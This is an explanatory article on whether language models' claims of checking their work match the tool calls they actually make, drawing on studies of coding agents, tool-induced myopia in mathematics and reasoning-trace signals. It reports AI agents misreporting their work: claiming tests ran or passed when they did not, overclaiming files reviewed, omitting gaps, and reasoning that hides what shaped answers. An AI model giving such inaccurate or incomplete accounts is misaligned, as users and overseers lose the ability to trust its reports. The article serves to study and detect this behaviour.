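# Whether a language model's claims of checking match the checks it performs with tools

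## What a claim of checking says, and what would make it true

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Many current models can also use tools, which means they can call another program to run code, search the web or open a file, and then continue from the result. A model that works through a long task this way, choosing its own next step, is called an agent. Models that use tools often write about checking as they work. For example, a model may write "Let's verify numerically" just before a piece of code, or "I ran the tests and they pass" in its closing message to the user. Both are checking phrases, a term for any statement by a model that it will check, is checking or has checked something.

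People rely on these phrases because they rarely watch the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers often hand a task to a coding agent and come back to a written report, which is their main account of what the agent changed and established. They annotated 435 such reports from real sessions, and 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's account of its work matches what it did and what produced its answer. Because of how tool use works, a claim such as "I tested it" can be unfaithful in several ways.

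### How a model uses a tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contains the flat statement that "the model never runs anything on its own." A model can only write a request in a fixed format, and other software has to act on it. The exchange goes like this:

1. A developer's application sends the model the user's message, together with a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in plain language and a specification of the inputs it accepts.
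2. The model generates a response. This may contain ordinary text, and it may contain a tool call, which is a structured block with the tool's name, the inputs and an identifying code.
3. The application takes the inputs out of the block and runs the tool. For a few tools, such as web search, the model company's own servers do this part.
4. The tool's output goes back to the model with the same identifying code, added to everything that came before.
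5. The model continues from this longer text, either with an answer or with another call.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for the company's models. The transcript of a run is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results.

In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model's response has two blocks, the sentence "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you" and a call to a weather tool with the city and temperature unit as inputs. The application runs the tool and returns "15 degrees". In another version, the weather service is down and the application returns an error message, so the model has announced a check and requested it correctly but has no weather to report.

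The sentence and the call sit side by side, but they are separate outputs. The application acts on the call and ignores the sentence. Delete the sentence, and the tool runs all the same. Delete the call, and nothing runs, however definite the sentence sounds. (Whether writing the sentence makes a model more likely to go on to the call is a different matter, which concerns how the model generates text.)

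Either can therefore occur alone. A response may contain no call at all, as OpenAI's guide reminds developers, and nothing in the format stops such a response from including a promise to check. The reverse case can even arise by design. Some Claude models let a developer force a tool call, and Anthropic's *Define tools* warns that the call then arrives with no sentence in front of it, even if the developer has explicitly asked for one. (The newest Claude models, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, do not accept forced calls.)

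A model may also announce a check, with a line such as "I'll start by checking the logs", because a developer told it to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends asking the model for a short "preamble" before the first tool call of a long task, because users notice how long they wait for the first visible text. The guide says this can make the product feel more responsive "without changing the underlying task".

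### Announcements, reports and silence

An announcement is a checking phrase that comes before the call it refers to. It commits the model to very little. "Let's verify numerically" does not specify which numbers, and it makes no claim about the result, which does not exist yet. But an announcement can fail to match what the model does next. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) lists four mismatches in its grading rubric: the model never makes the declared call, calls a different tool, calls the right tool with other inputs, or makes a call that nothing in the conversation led up to. An announced search still counts as consistent if the model reasons for a while before searching. The call counts as missing only if the whole turn ends without it.

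An agent that reports a check in the past tense claims much more. If it writes "I ran the tests and they pass", it claims that the tests ran and that they passed, and most readers will also assume that these were the tests that mattered. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent's transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work, so an agent can overclaim about a correct answer and give an honest account of a failed one.

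Silence is harder to judge because the model has made no claim that could be false. A model may run a check without mentioning it, which usually does the user little harm, but it may also leave a gap in the work without mentioning it. When agents had not opened every file in a review, Smyth and colleagues sorted the responses into admissions, which disclosed the gap, explicit overclaims, which denied it, and omissions, which neither disclosed it nor claimed that the review was complete. They count both overclaims and omissions as misleading. That seems right for a user who asked for a full review, though an omission gives a critic less to point to. A model may also fail to mention a change of method, as when it uses a computed result where the task needs a derivation (silent substitution), perhaps because its reasoning has narrowed to what the tool can compute (tool-induced myopia).

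### Four questions about one sentence

Someone who reads a report of a check can ask four things about it:

- Did the check take place?
- Did it cover what the model claims it covered?
- Does its result support the conclusion?
- Did it affect the answer?

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The model writes the function and then says, "I tested it on ordinary years and century years, and it follows the rule." Four quite different transcripts could end with this claim.

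Suppose first that the model wrote the function and then a sentence claiming to have tested it, but the transcript contains no tool call. No test took place, so the claim is false even if the function is correct.

Or suppose the model does make a call, which runs the function on 2023 and 2024. Both results are right, but the test included no century year, so a function that only checked divisibility by 4 would also have passed. Yang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it against a mock client, a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. But the test had not used the program's actual services, and the plugin hung when the user tried again.

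In a third transcript, the call covers 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, as claimed. But the test code only checks that the function returns true or false without crashing, and then prints "4 passed". A function with the wrong rule would have passed too, so the result does not support the conclusion. Yang and colleagues also describe a real case of this kind. An agent ran Biome, a program that looks for errors and bad formatting in code, and kept only the summary line of its output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." Biome can print that summary line even when it has found problems, and a later check did find a formatting error.

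In the last transcript, the test compares all four years with the right answers and all four match, so everything in the model's sentence is true. The test may still have had no influence on what the model sent. A passing test normally leaves the answer as it was, so the unchanged function isn't evidence either way. Whether the test had any influence depends on what the model would have done after a failure. To find out, someone could replay the run from the tool result onwards, with the output altered so that 1900 comes back wrong. If the model sends the same function and the same sentence, the check did not affect the answer.

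The order of events occasionally settles whether a tool's result influenced an answer, because a result that arrives after the answer cannot have influenced it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a mode in which this could happen, since the model can keep reasoning, or answer independent parts of a request, while a tool is still running.

If no check took place, the other questions don't arise. If one did, a yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the next, and which question matters most depends on who is asking. The user in the last transcript can read the passing test and rely on the function, regardless of what the model would have done if the test had failed. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's account describes its own decision-making can't learn that from the passing test.

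### Earlier research on faithful reasoning

Researchers have studied influence in a setting without tools. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought. Models specially trained to do this produce long reasoning traces, and some providers show users only a summary of them. The steps look like an explanation of the answer, and researchers have asked whether they are one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to guide the decision. By this definition, altering a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should really depend on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning should omit nothing critical. The paper adds soundness, meaning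 that the steps follow proper standards such as logic, but applies it less strictly because a model may reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Models were given multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples. In one version, the options in the examples were reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning and gave detailed arguments for whatever answer they had picked.

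Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models with long reasoning traces. They put hints to the answer into the questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve models with downloadable weights and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. In a keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer is told much less. These measurements are uncertain, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers who caution that tests of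 this kind can overstate unfaithfulness.

A model's description of its method can be wrong even when no one has planted a hint. Barez and colleagues cite work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the internal computation resembled a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

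Smyth and colleagues point out that overclaiming about tool use is related to unfaithful reasoning but is a different fault. Unfaithful reasoning leaves out what drove an answer, while an overclaim misreports what the agent did. Overclaims are much easier to catch.

### What a transcript can settle

When a model writes "let me double-check that" and then repeats a calculation in words, the words are the only evidence that a check occurred. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such verbal rechecks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, using traces of four models working on mathematics problems. They had to ask another model, GPT-5, to read the rechecks and judge whether they had found mistakes. GPT-5 judged that about 85–95% only confirmed the earlier step. That figure is ambiguous, since most of the earlier steps may have been right. But when the researchers cut off rechecks of kinds that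 had seldom found errors in the past, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens (the pieces of text they generate) with about the same accuracy, so many of those rechecks were making no difference to the answers.

A tool call leaves a record separate from the model's prose, and an outside program supplies the result. Readers of the record can therefore look up whether a check took place, and often how much it covered. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if at least one line found nowhere else in the collection entered the agent's context through a tool. This standard is generous, since an agent can meet it without reading most of the file, but a script can apply it without judging anyone's prose. The records must be complete. Some agents pass work to subagents, whose activity the software stores separately, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before counting.

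Deciding whether a check supports the conclusion takes more judgement, because someone has to work out what the output is evidence of. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong or unsupported. Even with the transcripts, they could not classify 56 of these claims, because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time. A transcript shows the order of events but little about whether a check influenced the answer. Young describes earlier experiments by Lanham and colleagues that cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed, and how much it changed varied substantially from task to task. The same kind of experiment could be done with tools by altering a tool's output and replaying the run.

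## Computation in place of derivation, announced and unannounced

A model can announce a check, run it, report the result correctly and still leave its conclusion unsupported. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where a problem may concern infinitely many numbers but a program that tries them one at a time tests only finitely many.

### Six consecutive integers

Art of Problem Solving's *2017 JBMO Problems/Problem 1* gives a problem from the Junior Balkan Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The numbers 6 to 11 are one such set, because 6·9 + 7·8 = 54 + 56 = 110 = 10·11.

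*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) includes a solution by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had access to a Python interpreter. The model started with algebra, calling the smallest of the six consecutive numbers n. It paired the two largest numbers, whose product is (n+4)(n+5), and paired the other four in each of the three possible ways. Only one of the three resulting equations has a whole-number solution, n = 6. The model then stopped deriving and wrote that it could "systematically check all 15 partitions" with a script. It ran the script for each n up to some bound and got three sets, which begin at 1, 2 and 6. It wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions", then gave the three sets as the answer without the hedge.

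The answer is right, but the search doesn't show that no other sets exist. The script would have missed any set that began beyond the bound, and a bound of a million would have the same problem. A pattern sometimes holds for many cases before it fails. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41², which is not prime.

One inequality closes the gap. The product that stands alone on one side of the equation can't be larger than the product of the two largest numbers, (n+4)(n+5) = n² + 9n + 20. The two products on the other side use four different numbers from the set. Their sum is smallest when these are the four smallest numbers, with the least paired with the greatest, which gives n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) = 2n² + 6n + 2. Any solution must therefore satisfy

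2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20.

This rearranges to n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, and since n is positive, it is at most 6.

Only six sets remain. Six numbers form three pairs in 15 ways, and any of the three products can be the one that stands alone, which makes 45 equations for each n and 270 in total. A script checks these immediately, and its result is a proof. Art of Problem Solving uses the same bound and then rules out cases by hand. For example, the two multiples of 3 must be in the same pair, because otherwise exactly two of the three products would be divisible by 3 and the equation could not hold.

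So the same loop is only evidence unless the inequality has been established first, in which case it is conclusive. Gemini was close to having the inequality, since the last equation it solved by hand reduces to n² − 3n − 18 = 0, which has the same quadratic as the inequality. But Gemini used the equation only to find the solution n = 6.

A script could have covered every n, without a bound, by solving the 45 equations exactly instead of trying values of n. Each equation has 2n² on one side and n² on the other, so it is a quadratic with at most two solutions. The phrase "systematically check all 15 partitions" fits both such a script and the one Gemini ran, so a reader has to look at the code to tell which kind of check it was.

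### Seven models with and without an interpreter

Gemini used a search in place of the missing inequality, a fault that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call tool-induced myopia. They limit the term to cases where the model called the tool correctly, the code ran without errors, and the task needed reasoning that the tool could not supply. The term doesn't cover a model that uses Python to evaluate a determinant and writes out the rest of the derivation.

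To measure the fault, the researchers built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. The candidates came from four existing collections, and GPT-5 judged whether code would help with each problem and whether code alone would solve it. Two of the researchers then labelled 40 problems, and both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of those it had judged "helpful but not sufficient". That is a rough figure from a small sample, but it suggests that a fair number of the problems don't belong in PyMath, and relying on code is not a fault for any that code alone can solve.

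They set 1,000 of these problems to seven models, with and without a code interpreter. A model that had the interpreter could decide for itself when to use it. The researchers compared the two versions on four measures:

- Final accuracy is the share of problems with the right answer.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- The win rate comes from direct comparisons. GPT-5 read both versions' solutions to a problem in random order, scored them for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and algebra, and picked the one with fewer errors.
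- The step-level score comes from a process reward model, a smaller model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics to judge whether each step is correct.

The last three measures cover only problems where the model's final answer was correct, because the researchers wanted to know how the models had argued for those answers. All figures in the table are percentages, and the arrows point from the version without the interpreter to the version with it.

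| Model | Final accuracy | Miss rate | Comparisons won with the interpreter | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
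| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the models with an interpreter were right more often but wrote somewhat less complete solutions. The miss rate rose slightly for every model. Even without tools, the models' correct solutions lacked almost half of the reference steps. Some of those steps were probably unnecessary, since a model that solves the problem by a different valid method is still counted as missing the reference steps. The step-level scores are hard to take at face value, because GPT-5, the most accurate model, scored lowest and GPT-4.1-mini highest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of such scorers on long, complex solutions, and use the scores mainly to compare each model with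 and without the interpreter.

Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini do not fit the pattern of better answers and worse arguments. The interpreter raised o4-mini's accuracy by 19.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 4's by 12.5, together more than four fifths of the total gain, while the other five models gained only 1.3 points on average. These two were also the only models that won more comparisons with the interpreter than without it, so on this measure the models that benefited most from the tool did not produce worse solutions.

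The types of error may explain part of this. GPT-5 sorted errors by type in cases where both versions had the right answer. Logic errors were more common with the interpreter for all seven models, though by only 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the interpreter, Claude Opus 4 made more unsupported assumptions (up 5.8 points) but fewer strategy errors (down 9.0) and algebra errors (down 10.3). A judge that adds up errors could easily rate such a solution higher, even if the solution assumes something it should prove. Claude's step-level score still fell by 20 points.

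*From Proof to Program* reports in its abstract that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often. This figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of comparisons without the interpreter and 41.4% with it (58.6 is 1.415 times 41.4). But GPT-4.1-mini used the interpreter on only 16.4% of the problems, even when it was available. Claude Opus 4 used it on 99.8% of the problems and, by the same calculation, won about 42% more often with the tool than without. The figure in the abstract is therefore weak evidence about how running code affects an argument.

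The number of calls gives better evidence. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by whether they used 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 or at least 12 tool calls. For most models, solutions with more calls lost more often to the version without tools, missed more reference steps and had lower step-level scores. Some of these trends reversed in the top group, which contained few solutions. They also tested whether complicated code explained these results, and found no significant correlation between the miss rate and the code's length or number of branches.

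It's less clear that the calls cause the weaker arguments. A model probably runs more code when it can't derive the answer, and its written argument would then be weak anyway. The comparisons guard against this to some extent, because both versions are given the same problem, but the trends in the other two measures could come from difficulty alone. Counting only correct answers introduces a similar bias. With the interpreter, o4-mini solved many problems that it failed without one, and these are likely the ones whose answers it was least able to derive. If each version's miss rate covers its own correct answers, the version with the interpreter is graded on a harder set.

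*Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, Megagon Labs, states that giving models tools can "actually hurt their reasoning ability". This claim goes further than the data, because the study measured written solutions, and a model may leave out a derivation it could have produced.

### The wording that comes before the gap

None of the four measures detects myopia directly, so the researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model. They considered only solutions that had a correct answer, had lost the comparison with the version without tools, and contained errors according to the step-level scorer. From these, they took the ten with the highest miss rates for each model. Two of the researchers read the solutions independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini showed it more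 often than the Gemini models did.

This percentage doesn't show how common myopia is, because the researchers picked the most suspicious solutions they could find. It is more useful for judging the measures, since almost half of the solutions that all of them flagged turned out not to be myopic.

The two readers copied out the phrases that came before the fault or signalled it in the 38 myopic solutions. They merged nearly identical phrases and sorted the rest into four families. The last column of the table gives the question each kind of computation leaves unanswered.

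| Family | Examples | Distinct wordings | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical or empirical checking | "let's verify numerically"; "one checks numerically" | 17 | That the claim also holds for values the code did not try |
| Verification with code | "let's double-check with code"; "use Python to analyze" | 13 | That the code tests the general claim and not just some cases of it |
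| Approximation or convergence | "results seem to be converging"; "verify this pattern" | 12 | That the limit exists and is exactly the proposed value |
| Systematic search | "let's check more values systematically"; "exhaustive check up to x" | 4 | That nothing lies outside the range searched |

The third column counts different wordings, so it doesn't show how often any of them occurred.

Most of these announcements are true. Tool-induced myopia by definition involves a correct tool call and code that runs, so when a model writes "let's verify numerically" in one of these solutions, a numerical computation normally follows and usually covers what the model said it would. The error is in the step from the result to the conclusion. A reader who expects the computation to establish the claim has inferred more than the model wrote. The phrase is a sign that the model may be about to skip a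 proof.

The warning matters more for some claims than for others. One of the 38 solutions, by OpenAI's o4-mini, concerns a "lame king", a chess king that cannot move straight up or down. It starts in a corner of a 7×7 board, and the problem asks for the most squares it can visit without repeating one. The model correctly answered 43. Proving this requires showing that a path of 43 squares exists and that no path is longer. A computer search can prove the first part, since any path it finds can be checked square by square.

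The second part needs an argument, and o4-mini's is incomplete. The model counted how often the path crosses from one column to the next, but this showed only that a tour of the whole board needs at least 7 moves, which is useless here. It then asserted that a "sharper" count gives a maximum of 42 moves, without giving that count. A short proof exists. Every move takes the piece into a neighbouring column, so its path alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. The three even-numbered columns have only 21 squares. The path starts in an odd-numbered column, so it can visit at most 22 squares in the odd-numbered columns. It can therefore visit at most 43 squares in total, and so make at most 42 moves.

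The o4-mini solution also shows that such an announcement can be vague about whether a computation happened. The model wrote that "one checks by explicit construction" that a suitable path exists, for instance by a computer search or by drawing it. Mathematicians often use "one checks" to mean that the reader could do the check, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the model ran a search.

In another of the printed solutions, Claude Opus 4 worked on a problem about sets of points whose answer is a formula valid for every n ≥ 2. After several rounds of writing and repairing code, it found that its results for n = 2, 3 and 4 matched 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n, and wrote "Let me verify this pattern more carefully". The formula is correct, but the three results, 0, 1 and 4, also match (n − 2)². The two formulas first differ at n = 5, where they give 11 and 9. Running the code for n = 5 could rule out the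 second formula, but testing more cases could not prove the first, however many were tested.

### Substitution without an announcement

In silent substitution, the model also replaces a derivation with a computation, but includes no such phrase. A model runs the search over the six consecutive integers, then writes that the only sets begin at 1, 2 and 6, without mentioning the search or giving the inequality. The reader of the final answer sees an assertion where the problem calls for a proof. The transcript would still show a tool call with a loop in it, so a critic who had the transcript could work out where the answer came from. But with no phrase to search for, the critic would have to know or work out which step was missing.

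Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that the less capable models in their audit often announced the shift from derivation to computation, while more capable ones such as GPT-5 used code output in place of missing derivations without saying so. If that holds generally, a list of warning phrases will be least useful for the strongest models, whose solutions people are also most likely to trust.

There is little evidence that silent substitution becomes more common as models improve. The audit covered ten solutions by GPT-5, and because myopia appeared in about half of the whole sample, the remark about silence probably rests on even fewer. That is enough to show that silent substitution occurs but not to establish a trend, especially since the models also differ in how much of their text people outside the company can see.

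According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company does not release the raw reasoning of its reasoning models. Developers can request a summary of it, and preambles before tool calls are separate messages labelled as commentary. GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning, so the researchers could see anything it wrote before running code. GPT-5 may have written "let's brute-force this" in reasoning that the researchers never saw, even if its answer didn't mention it. This is quite plausible, because in Young's keyword count, reasoning traces acknowledged planted hints about three times as often as final answers did.

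Current Claude models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that developers never receive the raw reasoning, only a summary, and that the newest models omit even the summary unless developers ask for it. Another setting hides the reasoning but shows the brief progress updates that some models write between tool calls. So two people could watch the same run and only one might see the announcement. A different model writes the summaries, so a phrase like "let's verify numerically" in a summary may be the summarising model's wording. Anyone comparing how often models announce their checks would first have to make sure they can see the same kinds of text from each model.

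### Sound solutions with the same phrases

The researchers collected their phrases only from solutions they had already judged to be myopic. How often the same phrases occur in sound solutions is unknown, so it is also unknown how strongly a phrase points to a missing proof. The researchers rightly call the phrases indicators of myopia, not definitive proof of it. A few could hardly indicate myopia at all, such as "after simplification", which is common in ordinary algebra.

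Many of the phrases probably appear in sound work too. A mathematician who has proved a formula may try it on a few numbers to catch a slip, and "let's verify numerically" would accurately describe this. Some models do the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a pattern it calls confirmatory tool usage, in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking ran Python to verify reasoning it had already done rather than to solve the problem directly. A reader who treated every such phrase as a sign of myopia would wrongly count these checks against the model.

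Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue more broadly that code lets a model solve problems it could not realistically solve in text, and they prove a version of this claim. Their proof uses a problem whose answer includes the output of a random function, a string of m binary digits with no pattern to exploit. A model that can call the function gets the string, while a model limited to text has to guess it and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The text-only model's chance of producing the same full solution is therefore smaller by that factor, which makes it practically zero for large m.

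The example is artificial, but Lin and Xu also make the argument in practical terms. A model can write a loop over ten million numbers in a few dozen tokens of code, but checking the numbers one by one in text would take far more tokens than it can handle. In their experiments on competition mathematics, a model with Python solved more problems than its text-only counterpart when both had many attempts. The advantage extended to problems that called for abstract insight as well as heavy calculation.

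Lin and Xu observed a habit they call insight-to-computation transformation, in which a model first reasons its way to a form of the problem that code can settle and then runs the code. The complete solution to the six-integers problem follows this pattern, with the inequality as the insight and the 270 equations as the computation. There is nothing wrong with using code to finish the problem, and a text-only model might get lost in the cases. But Lin and Xu count correct answers, which doesn't distinguish a solution that contains the inequality from one that lacks it. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues. A tool can help a model answer a wider range of problems correctly even though some of its correct answers lack a proof.

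Models do not always accept a tool's output. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review more than 32,000 solutions by openly available models trained to use code. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's own reasoning and the tool's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code correctly gave the square of the distance as 17, but the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and kept that answer. For every combination of model and test that the researchers examined, at least 15% of the errors occurred even though the tool had returned the right result.

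These models were fairly small (4 to 32 billion parameters) and their solutions came from different tests, so the results don't contradict the study of myopia, but they are evidence against any general rule that models with a tool rely on it too much. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports something similar for models that use tools to examine images. The tools raised overall accuracy, but the gain came from a minority of runs. In many others, the model either failed to use the visual evidence the tools returned or called the tools in an incoherent order.

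### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all seven models in the study, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on models released in 2026. The closest evidence shows that recent models still rely heavily on brute force. In *MathConstraint* (2026), a test of 329 combinatorial problems, access to Python raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score from 18.5% to 70.5%. Loops that try possibilities made up 60% of Sonnet's code calls and 54% of Claude Opus's. Grok 4.20, by contrast, used a dedicated constraint solver for 44% of its calls.

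In a finite combinatorial problem, a search through every possibility is a proof, and a valid arrangement found by brute force is still valid, so these numbers aren't evidence of myopia. *MathConstraint* shows that recent models use enumeration when they can, but not whether they also do so where enumeration isn't enough, as in the six-integers problem.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) is closer in design to the myopia study, because it removes tools from otherwise unchanged agents. It pairs two models, Qwen and Kimi, with two agent frameworks (the software that runs a model's loop of calls and results) and tests them on science questions and competition mathematics. Removing the tools lowered average accuracy in three of four cases in the ZeroClaw framework, but raised it in three of four in OpenCode. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, Kimi in OpenCode gave 116 correct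 answers in 120 attempts without tools and 104 with them. With tools, however, it solved every problem at least once, while without them it solved 29 problems on all four attempts and never solved the remaining one.

So even the gain in accuracy depends on the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* also notes that its comparison changes the model's instructions along with the tools. That is a reasonable worry about the older study too, because GPT-4.1-mini so rarely ran any code. Both newer tests score answers, and scoring only the answer would give full marks to Gemini's solution of the six-integers problem. A real replication would need people or a well-tested judge to read the solutions. It would also need to sample them at random, so that the sound ones show how often a model writes "let's verify numerically" when the solution already contains a proof.

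## The case that checking phrases are useful signals

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the phrases they found before missing proofs, such as "let's verify numerically", as "indicative rather than definitive". This cautious verdict still allows a fairly favourable view of checking phrases in general, because a phrase can be informative without being conclusive if it turns up more often in one kind of case than in another.

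On this view, what a model writes about its doubts and checks varies with how the work is going. A model near the limit of its abilities writes differently from one with an easy problem, and a reader who knows the difference can use it to judge how the work is going. An occasional "let me check that" with no check after it would then be a reason to give the phrase less weight, but not to ignore it. Detectors that look for false claims of success in an agent's wording depend on the same idea.

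### Hedges and checks in a reasoning trace

The best numbers for this view come from Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, who tried to predict from the words in a reasoning trace whether the final answer was right. They counted two kinds of marker. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", express doubt. Verification markers, such as "let me check" and "substitute back", suggest that the model is doing something about it. The hedge-to-verify ratio is

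hedges ÷ (verification markers + 1).

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a trace has no verification markers. The higher the ratio, the more likely the answer is to be wrong. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6 ÷ 3 = 2. With five checks, it would score 6 ÷ 6 = 1, because the model followed up more of its doubts.

Models differ in how they express doubt, so the researchers built separate word lists for each one. They began by asking four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are uncertain and 50 that people use when they test an answer through a concrete action such as recalculating it. They kept words that appeared in at least three of the five lists from at least three of the four models. After removing outliers, they selected the ten most typical words of each kind, including "possibly" and "maybe" for uncertainty and "recheck"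 and "prove" for verification.

The next step was to find the phrases that each tested model actually uses. The researchers took 90 of its reasoning traces and collected every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of them. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to score each phrase g:

Δ(g) = similarity of g to the verification words − similarity of g to the hedges.

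The researchers put phrases with a clearly positive score in the verification list and those with a clearly negative score in the hedge list, and discarded the rest. This procedure doesn't use information about which answers were right, so it can't have picked phrases simply because they happened to occur in wrong answers.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on multiple-choice questions: 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 300 reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, and 300 questions on many academic subjects from MMLU-Pro. Two Qwen3 models and two GPT OSS models supplied full reasoning traces, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied only summaries.

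The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). The table compares the ratio with the confidence the model states as a percentage, and with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question ten times.

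| Score | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, traces with at least one hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ratio and stated confidence combined | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The first column is good evidence that the words carry information. Counting words in one trace worked about as well as asking the question ten times, with about a tenth of the computation. Combining the word count with stated confidence did better than stated confidence alone, so the wording of the trace must contain information that the stated percentage leaves out. The figures are averages over separate runs, each with one model and one question set, so they can't simply reflect weak models hedging more than strong ones.

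Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedges, and 1,330 of those (96.1%) led to the right answer. Accuracy over all the questions was about 80%, which implies roughly 75% for the traces with a hedge. One annotator reviewed the 54 apparent errors in the traces without hedges and judged that only eight were clear mistakes by the model, attributing the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. But the annotator did not look for mistakes among the answers marked right, so 96.1% is safer than a figure adjusted for this review.

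How often the absence of hedges helps depends on the model. More than half of the summaries from Claude and Grok had no hedges, compared with 4.3% of the full traces from the smallest Qwen model. Gemini produced only seven hedge-free summaries, and four of those led to the right answer.

These results are compatible with the study of myopia. "Let's verify numerically" would count as a verification marker here, and so as a sign that the answer is right, whereas Fatahi Bayat and colleagues treat it as a sign that a proof is missing. Both can be true of the same solution, since the myopic solutions in their audit all had correct answers. The meaning of a checking phrase therefore depends on whether the reader is judging the answer or the argument.

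### How much the checking words contribute

The 96.1% figure describes traces without hedges. Such a trace has a ratio of zero and counts as probably correct, however many verification markers it contains. Among traces with hedges, where verification markers can affect the ratio, the ratio by itself was the weakest of the four scores in the table.

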